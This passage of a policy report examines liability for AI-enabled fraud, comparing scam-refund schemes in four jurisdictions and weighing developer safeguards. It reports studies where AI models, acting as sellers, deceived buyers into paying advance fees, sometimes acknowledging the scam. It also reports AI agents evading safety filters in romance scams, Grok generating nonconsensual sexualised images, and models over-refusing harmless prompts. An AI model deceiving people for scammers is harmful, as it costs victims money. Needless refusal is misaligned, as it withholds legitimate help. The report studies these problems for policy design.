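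Some scammers may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Frontier Economics adds £18 million for the likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, then subtracts the whole £39 million rise in scam payments abroad. The result lies between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects the true figure to be a net benefit, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but Frontier Economics has no estimate of the increase.

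None of these figures separates out scams that used AI, and they are least informative about investment scams, which account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. In 594 British cases handled by Refundee, a company that represents victims, people took an average of 18 months to report an investment scam, so many such scams from the rule's first year were still missing from the data. Victims who wait that long could also lose their refunds, since they normally have to notify their bank within 13 months.

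### Whether refunds make customers careless

The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign that people take less care when they expect a refund, though economic theory gives some reason to worry that they will. Firms rejected 3 per cent of claims for lack of care in the refund rule's first 18 months, and 2 per cent in early 2026.

However, rejections are a poor measure of customers' carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that they struggle to use the exception even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it in more than a quarter of cases and others never did, which probably reflects company policy more than customers' behaviour. Firms also rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam. A few firms suspect that such claims have become more common but cannot prove it.

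A more convincing reason for the lack of any visible effect is that few people know about the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of it, and the prospect of a refund cannot make people less careful if they don't know about it. The early results therefore cannot show how people will behave once the rule is well known. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake sales, where people might be most tempted to take a chance. But scammers also seem to have been splitting large sums into several smaller payments, which would raise the count even if customers were just as careful as before.

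Refunds are unlikely to make people very careless. In the same survey, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects such as distress or shame, which a refund does not remove. People are also poor at detecting cloned voices even when they try, so listening for them was already preventing few losses. A small deduction like Britain's £100 gives customers some reason to check a cheap purchase without ruining anyone.

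### Singapore and the order of liability

Britain's rule does not require payment from the companies through which scammers reach their victims. According to regulator data cited by Frontier Economics, 30 per cent of fraud by value starts on online platforms and another 31 per cent starts with calls and texts. The Payment Systems Regulator plans a formal consultation on the British policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

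Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has included mobile operators since 16 December 2024. It sets duties for banks and operators, and a firm pays only if it fails to carry them out, as Fintech News Singapore's *MAS Shared Responsibility Framework* explains. The regulators call the order of liability a "waterfall":

1. The bank bears the loss if it breached one of its duties.
2. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator did not, the operator bears the loss.
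3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

The order reflects the regulators' view that banks should be primarily accountable. According to Malay Mail (2023), when the regulators proposed the framework, they knew of no other country that made telecoms companies share scam losses.

IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) covers only payments that the customer did not authorise, typically after a scammer has obtained the customer's login details through a fake website. It does not cover people whom a scammer persuades to make the transfer themselves.

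A bank that has met every listed duty also has no reason under the framework to do more, whereas a British bank still pays for the scams it fails to stop. Regulators therefore have to update the duties as scams change. After public consultation, for example, they added a duty for banks to monitor for fraud, according to Goh and Tok in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. The regulators do not appear to have published results by early December 2026, so the framework's effects cannot yet be compared with those of Britain's rules.

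### Australia's duties for three industries

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also makes compensation depend on a firm's failure, but it covers more industries and more kinds of scam. In May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that it would apply first to banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms. The platforms on the draft list were social media, search engines and instant messaging.

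These firms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, and manage the risk internally. Separate codes for each industry will spell out the "reasonable steps" that several of these duties require, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the maximum penalty is A$50 million per breach and that victims will be able to sue for damages.

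Victims will also have a cheaper alternative to court. Since 1 September 2026, the designated firms have had to belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free complaints service. Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so there are no results to examine yet.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses below A$3,000. That makes sense, because working out which of three companies was at fault could cost more than the loss. The banks are wary of generous compensation. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) says the rules should not make Australia more attractive to scammers and should encourage customers to take sensible precautions.

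### The EU's new payment rules

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is nearly law. National governments adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

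The main new refund is for consumers who pay a scammer who posed as their bank and contacted them through a channel that appeared to belong to it, such as its telephone number. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and it must first ask for the customer's version of events.

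This rule does not cover scammers who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. In 2024 Parliament wanted to cover impersonation of any "relevant entity of a public or private nature", according to Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024). That would have helped people who paid a scammer posing as a police officer, but probably not those who paid one posing as their son.

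Banks will also have to check that the recipient's name matches the account number on every credit transfer, and repay the customer if they get this wrong. TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* reports that they will be liable if they lack adequate fraud controls. When a customer raises a spending limit by app or telephone, the new limit will take effect only after four hours by default, giving a panicking customer time to think.

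Platforms will be liable for the first time, though only to banks. If someone tells a platform about fraudulent content and the platform leaves it up, a bank that has refunded a victim can recover the money from the platform, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This seems to leave a large gap, because someone who loses money after seeing an investment advertisement featuring a fake celebrity usually has no right to a refund from the bank, so the platform would have nothing to repay. The technology trade group CCIA Europe still objects, complaining in Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* that the deal sides with big banks and telecoms companies and helps fraudsters.

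### Who would pay the mother's $20,000

The table assumes that each scheme is fully in force, that the mother lives where it applies and that the money went to a domestic account.

| Scheme | Who bears the $20,000 | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Her bank and the receiving bank, half each, apart from a possible £100 deduction | She bears it all if she sent the money abroad or to a crypto exchange |
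| Singapore | The mother | A bank or mobile operator that breached a duty would pay if the scammer had stolen her login details and made the payment himself |
| Australia | The mother, unless a regulated firm failed in its duties | A finding that, for example, her bank ignored obvious signs of a scam |
| EU | The mother | Her bank pays if it failed to run the name check properly or lacked adequate fraud controls |

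In the EU, the name check could matter more to her than the rule on impersonation. The caller said the money was for a lawyer, but the account probably belonged to someone else. She would have a claim if her bank failed to warn her that the names did not match, but not if it warned her and she paid anyway.

### Whether AI developers should contribute

None of the four schemes makes the voice-cloning website or the developer of its model pay. According to Fintech News Switzerland, the EU's rules cover banks, payment companies and their technical suppliers and, in certain cases, telecoms companies and online platforms. A company such as Meta could owe money as the owner of a social network, but not for training the model that made a fake.

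Britain's experience is an argument for including developers. Before 2024, the firms that received stolen money had little financial reason to look for scammers among their customers. After they became liable for half of each refund, the firms with the worst records improved the most. A voice-cloning website is now in much the same position as those firms were before 2024, because somebody else refunds the victim and the bank that pays cannot make the website check for consent.

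The equal split works in Britain because the record of every bank transfer shows the two firms involved. A telephone scam leaves no record of the software that made the voice, so the mother's bank would find it as hard to identify the tool as she would. A levy on all AI developers would avoid the need to trace the tool. But if every developer paid the same rate, a company with strict consent checks would pay as much as one with none, and neither would have a reason to improve its checks.

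There is also a case for concentrating responsibility on banks. The National Law Review describes the view that financial institutions should play the biggest role because they handle the transactions and hold the customer data. A bank can stop a scam by delaying the payment, whatever tool the scammer used, even if no court could connect that tool to a developer.

Alison Lui and Andrea Miglionico argue in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that financial firms should share liability for scam losses with the people who create deepfakes, the social media platforms that spread them and the developers of the software used to make them. They note that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures against fraudulent content but does not make them directly liable to victims. They also propose that developers and platforms should need a licence before putting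 deepfake software into use, and could first test it under a regulator's supervision.

Lui and Miglionico would combine this with the Consumer Duty, a British rule that requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. They accept that the duty does not explicitly apply outside finance, so in its current form it could not cover most AI developers.

Licensing would let the regulator require a consent check before a voice-cloning tool was released, and it would give victims an identifiable company to pursue. But the makers of many harmless products would also bear the cost, and a scammer could still use an unlicensed model from abroad. Sharing losses would still depend on tracing each fake to the tool that made it.

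A more modest option is to copy the EU's rule for platforms. A bank that had refunded a victim could recover the money from a voice-cloning website if someone had already reported the scammer's account and the website had left it open. The bank would have to show that the fake was made with that account. This rule would give the website a reason to act on complaints, but not to check for consent before receiving one.

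## Which duties would lead developers to build safer systems

Making a voice-cloning company liable for fraud helps only if the company can do something to prevent it. Since 2025, journalists, consumer groups and researchers have tested many of the available safeguards and found that some companies leave out cheap ones and that some safeguards do not work.

### Consent checks and account verification

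A consent check requires the speaker to record a new sentence, then confirms that the words are right and the voice matches the one the customer wants to clone. The deployer is usually better placed to run the check because it deals with the customer, but the developer can build the check into the model it rents out. People who clone their own voice spend perhaps a minute on it. A producer who has only an actor's old recordings must find the actor first, and someone who has lost their voice to illness cannot do the check at all.

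Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, found that four of six companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also did more than the other four, but the testers found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. Biometric Update reports that one of the four pointed to its existing safeguards, including a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures. That block would not protect private individuals such as the student in the voice scam.

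Account verification makes it easier to find a deceiver afterwards. Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who supplied a name and an email address. Consumer Reports recommended collecting payment details so that investigators could trace misuse, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). This requires honest customers to give up some privacy. The tests of these companies recorded which checks they had, so the results cannot show how many frauds a good check would prevent.

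Law students at UCLA have since retested one of the six products, Speechify, for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July and addressed to the FTC and the state attorneys general. By then the service displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the students found that it did not check whether anyone had read it. Opening an account still required only an email address. The students also found no working filter on what a cloned voice could say, and produced several well-known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail after a car accident.

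The complaint against Speechify does not include the company's answer. If the complaint's findings are right, the service had what looked like a consent check, but it did not work. A regulator that asked only whether the website displayed a consent script would have passed the service.

### Refusing to help with deception

Chatbot companies usually filter users' requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, and filter its answers. The developer is best placed to do the training. These safeguards also deny help to honest users, such as novelists and fraud investigators, when the system mistakes them for criminals.

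Reuters (2025) tested six leading chatbots by asking them for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, but all six produced deceptive emails at some point. They sometimes refused a request in one session and granted it in another minutes later. The reporters and a Harvard researcher sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. The reporters had picked the most convincing emails from several dozen and sent no human-written ones for comparison, so the result does not show how much AI adds to a scammer's success.

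A larger test from Britain's AI Security Institute was more reassuring. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Of the 20,088 answers, 88.5 per cent were refusals or gave only generic information, while 5.6 per cent contained material a criminal could use immediately. Models helped more when the request did not reveal a criminal purpose, but even then they rarely gave much practical help.

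*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study for the security company F-Secure, tested models on doing a scammer's work, which is a different task from advising a scammer. Ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. The seller's instructions did not call this a scam. Each model held 120 conversations, playing both the seller and the simulated buyer.

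| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
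| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent. Real people might pay far less often, since these buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. The figures are better evidence of what the sellers were willing to do. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had acknowledged in its reasoning or messages that the sale might be a scam. In one of these, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included the words "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture.

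The whole experiment cost at most $18, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, a single $35 payment from a victim would cover more than 2,300 conversations, so raising the price of a chatbot would do little to discourage this fraud.

Refusal rates alone would be a poor basis for a legal standard. Claude Opus refused or warned in only 7 conversations, but in 88 others it let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer just as well. Muse warned buyers far more often, yet more of its buyers lost money.

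### Monitoring and records

A deployer can look for patterns across an account, such as a customer who clones many strangers' voices in a week. It can also use software to monitor conversations as they happen. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models as monitors on 240 scam conversations and 60 honest ones. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, intervened in 231 of the scams and one honest conversation. GPT-4o intervened in 12 honest conversations and Llama 3.1 8B in 19, while Qwen 2.5 7B missed every scam.

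As with human listeners, most alarms would be false if scams were rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, only about one in 18 of the best monitor's alarms would be correct. One error in 60 is also too little evidence to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. A service should therefore respond to an alarm with a mild step, such as requesting proof of consent, and close accounts only after more evidence.

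Ordinary filters may miss slow deceptions entirely, because each message can seem friendly when checked on its own. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* describes an experiment on romance scams in which popular safety filters detected none of the dialogues. After about a week of conversation, 46 per cent of people complied with a request from the AI agent, compared with 18 per cent for human operators.

Records do not stop the first fraud, but they may prevent later ones by making it easier to trace. A service could store the account number, the time and a compact fingerprint of each recording without keeping the recording itself. None of these studies measured how often such records help identify a deceiver, although xAI's reports about Grok users have led to arrests.

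### What pressure changed at Grok

The Grok case shows how a company reacts to intense public pressure. In early January 2026, Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) described users asking the chatbot to undress women in photographs and found several cases involving children. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). The company soon limited image generation and editing, but the criticism continued.

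On 14 January X announced wider restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries, according to Channels TV (2026).

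Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine journalists then tested the separate Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the subjects had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January. With samples this small, the difference could be chance. Grok's public account, however, was no longer producing such images in the same numbers.

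The company had acted first where the images were easiest for outsiders to see. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests the journalists tried, so a safer design was feasible. Grok also refused in every conversation in Squire's November test, which suggests that its maker can train a model to refuse consistently, but a good record on one kind of misuse evidently doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

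Quieter pressure has also had some effect. After Reuters told Google in 2025 that Gemini had helped with a phishing email, the company retrained the chatbot. Google did not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge how much they achieved.

### Evidence from other industries

Legal penalties can change the design of an online service. In September 2026 the British regulator Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not checking users' ages, and the site introduced age checks. This is only one case, and regulators can easily inspect an age check. Britain's refund rule for scams provides broader but inconclusive evidence that liability changes what firms do.

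Liability can also drive useful suppliers away. In the 1990s some American producers of plastics and other raw materials stopped selling to makers of medical implants, partly because of the cost of defending lawsuits. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers from most such suits if their materials met the buyer's specifications. A developer that earns a small fee from each deployer might refuse to serve small firms that make synthetic voices for disabled people. But a speech-model developer can often build a safeguard into what it supplies, whereas a plastics producer had little control over the design of an implant. That difference favours a rule that protects only developers who supply working safeguards.

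### Why liability depends on tracing

In the earlier worked example, deceivers using one voice model cause $1,000,000 of losses a year, and a $200,000 check by the developer would prevent $600,000 of them. That calculation assumed that the developer would pay for every loss. Suppose instead that victims trace the fake to its tool and win their claims in a share *t* of cases. Under strict liability, the check saves the developer:

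*t* × $600,000

The check is worth its cost to the developer only if *t* is above one third. If one victim in ten succeeds, the check saves the developer $60,000, which is less than it costs.

A developer can also reduce *t* by keeping poor records. Strict liability without a duty to keep records may therefore reward a company for making its output harder to trace. Courts could multiply damages to make up for the victims who never sue, but if only one victim in ten succeeded, they would have to award that victim ten times the loss. Few judges would award that much against a company that had been merely careless, or not careless at all.

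Suppose the law keeps strict liability but adds a safe harbour for any developer whose check passes an independent test. The check then saves the developer *t* × $1,000,000, because it also removes liability for the frauds it fails to prevent. It becomes worthwhile once *t* is above one fifth. However, targets bear the $400,000 of losses from those remaining frauds.

A regulator can impose fines without tracing, because it can open an account and test the product, as the UCLA students did. If it tested each service every other year and always caught a missing check, any fine above $400,000 would make the check worth its $200,000 annual cost.

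| Duty | What a developer gains from better safeguards | What it can do instead | Who is left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Fewer damages to pay | Keep poor records or few assets | Targets who cannot identify the tool |
| Negligence with a published standard | A strong defence in court | Meet the wording of the standard and no more | Targets deceived despite reasonable care |
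| Safe harbour for tested safeguards | Protection from liability | Design for the test and then stop improving | Targets of frauds the safeguards miss |
| Disclosure alone | Customers who value safety | Publish poor results and carry on | Every target without another claim |
| Fines | No penalty | Treat small fines as a business cost | Every target, unless the fines fund refunds |
| Compulsory insurance | Lower premiums, if insurers test safeguards | Pay the higher premium | Targets without a valid claim |

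If courts make a negligent developer pay only for the losses that the check would have prevented, the developer faces the same one-third threshold as under strict liability. A published standard helps because it makes carelessness easier to prove, which raises *t*.

Compulsory insurance ensures that a small company can pay, but it does not solve the tracing problem. An insurer that expects one victim in ten to succeed would offer a discount of about $60,000 for the check, the same amount that was too small to persuade the developer under strict liability. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums at first, because official fraud figures do not record which tools deceivers used.

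Disclosure is the weakest duty on the list, because the people a voice-cloning tool endangers are rarely its customers. It still supports other duties, since published test results give regulators and courts evidence they would otherwise have to gather themselves.

### How to design a safe harbour

A safe harbour should depend on whether a safeguard works in tests, since Speechify's script would satisfy a rule that only required a script. For voice cloning, independent testers could submit the voices of people who had not consented and count how many the service cloned. They should also count how many consenting speakers it turned away, so that a company could not pass by refusing nearly everyone. The protection should expire after about a year, because scammers adapt and a company that has passed has little reason to keep improving its safeguards.

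The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) summarises a different version by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who compare the companies that own large AI models to landlords because customers rent access to something the company controls. Chau and He regard these companies as the cheapest cost avoiders and would hold them liable for most misuse by default.

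A landlord could reduce its liability in two ways. It could limit unidentified customers to functions it had tested thoroughly, which would protect it from criminal liability for what they did, but not from all civil claims. For registered customers, it could keep records linking each request to its result, and the customer would then bear most of the responsibility. Further duties would apply to fakes of public figures, such as notifying the person shown. After a report of misuse, the landlord would have to stop anyone from producing the same content again.

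The proposal directly addresses the tracing problem, since a company would benefit from knowing its customers and keeping records. But identifying a scammer doesn't ensure that the victim is compensated. If the voice-cloning website had the scammer's real name and a copy of his script, it could shift liability to him, leaving the student's mother with a claim against a man abroad who had spent her money. The website would also have less reason to check for consent before making the clone. A better rule would reduce a company's liability only partly for keeping records, or remove it only when the victim can collect from the customer.

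Chau and He would also exempt companies that earn nothing from their models. That spares volunteers, but a large company could give away a model without safeguards and owe nothing for the results.

### Scammers who switch to open-weight models

Safeguards on hosted services may simply send deceivers to models they can run themselves. Some evidence supports this worry. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, two open-weight models with their safeguards removed gave immediately usable material in 22.5 per cent of answers, four times the overall rate. In Squire's test, buyers paid in 76 per cent of conversations with the six open-weight models and 40 per cent of those with the four closed ones.

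But all ten of Squire's models ran on hosted services. Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which a court or regulator can reach as a deployer. The company can verify accounts and monitor for abuse even though it did not train the model. Only deceivers who run a model on their own machines avoid these checks entirely, and they need suitable equipment and some skill.

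Claburn reports a similar view from the Consumer Reports researcher, who accepts that open-source cloning tools complicate matters but still thinks it worthwhile to press companies for safeguards. Whether she is right depends on how many blocked deceivers succeed elsewhere. If more than two thirds do, the developer's check in the worked example is no longer worth its cost. Nobody appears to have measured the real proportion. A regulator could begin to measure it by recording which tools scammers use before and after a consent requirement is introduced.

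### Satire, accessibility and privacy

Developers who fear liability may block far too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured excessive refusal on biology questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 per cent of the time on 12 harmless prompts, each asked five times. Other models in the study refused almost nothing, even harmful requests. Fraud is a different subject, but developers who had to pay for it might become just as cautious.

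A duty to check consent would interfere less with legitimate uses if it were narrow. Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia, and reading text aloud in a stock voice needs no consent check because it copies nobody without permission. People who have lost their voices could prove their identity another way, such as through a clinic, and clone their voices from old recordings. Satirists are harder to accommodate, because a president will not consent to being mocked. A service could let an identified customer clone a politician's voice for parody if the recording began with an audible disclosure. The disclosure would weaken some parodies, but it would protect listeners better than an unmarked clone and leave more room for satire than a complete ban.

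Tracing creates its own risks, because a database that connects voices to names would attract hackers and could expose a whistleblower who disguises their voice. Limiting records to cloned voices would still let people speak anonymously in a stock voice. The law could also set a deletion date and require a court order to search the records. A scammer may still register with a stolen identity, so companies should not be allowed to rely on tracing alone.

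### Small developers and hidden uses

A $200,000 check might bankrupt a start-up, even though a large company could easily afford it. But exempting small firms would be a mistake, because scammers would soon learn which websites were exempt. A small company could instead buy a consent check from a specialist and qualify for the safe harbour if that check had passed the test. If the check later proved defective, the specialist would be the natural party to bear the loss.

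Developers also object that they cannot see what deployers do with their models. This is partly true of a company that rents out a speech model, which may receive a voice sample and a script without knowing who the customer is or whether the speaker agreed. But the company could require technical proof of consent before the model clones a voice, so that deployers could not quietly skip the check. It could also act on credible complaints by suspending deployers whose customers keep committing fraud.

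The objection is weaker for chatbots. In Squire's test, the model was instructed to discourage buyers from collecting the furniture and to get them to send money for delivery. The model could respond to the danger without an employee reading those instructions, and Grok did so every time. A developer can therefore fairly be held responsible for how its model responds to its input, and the deployer for what only the deployer could know, such as a customer's earlier complaints or a false identity.
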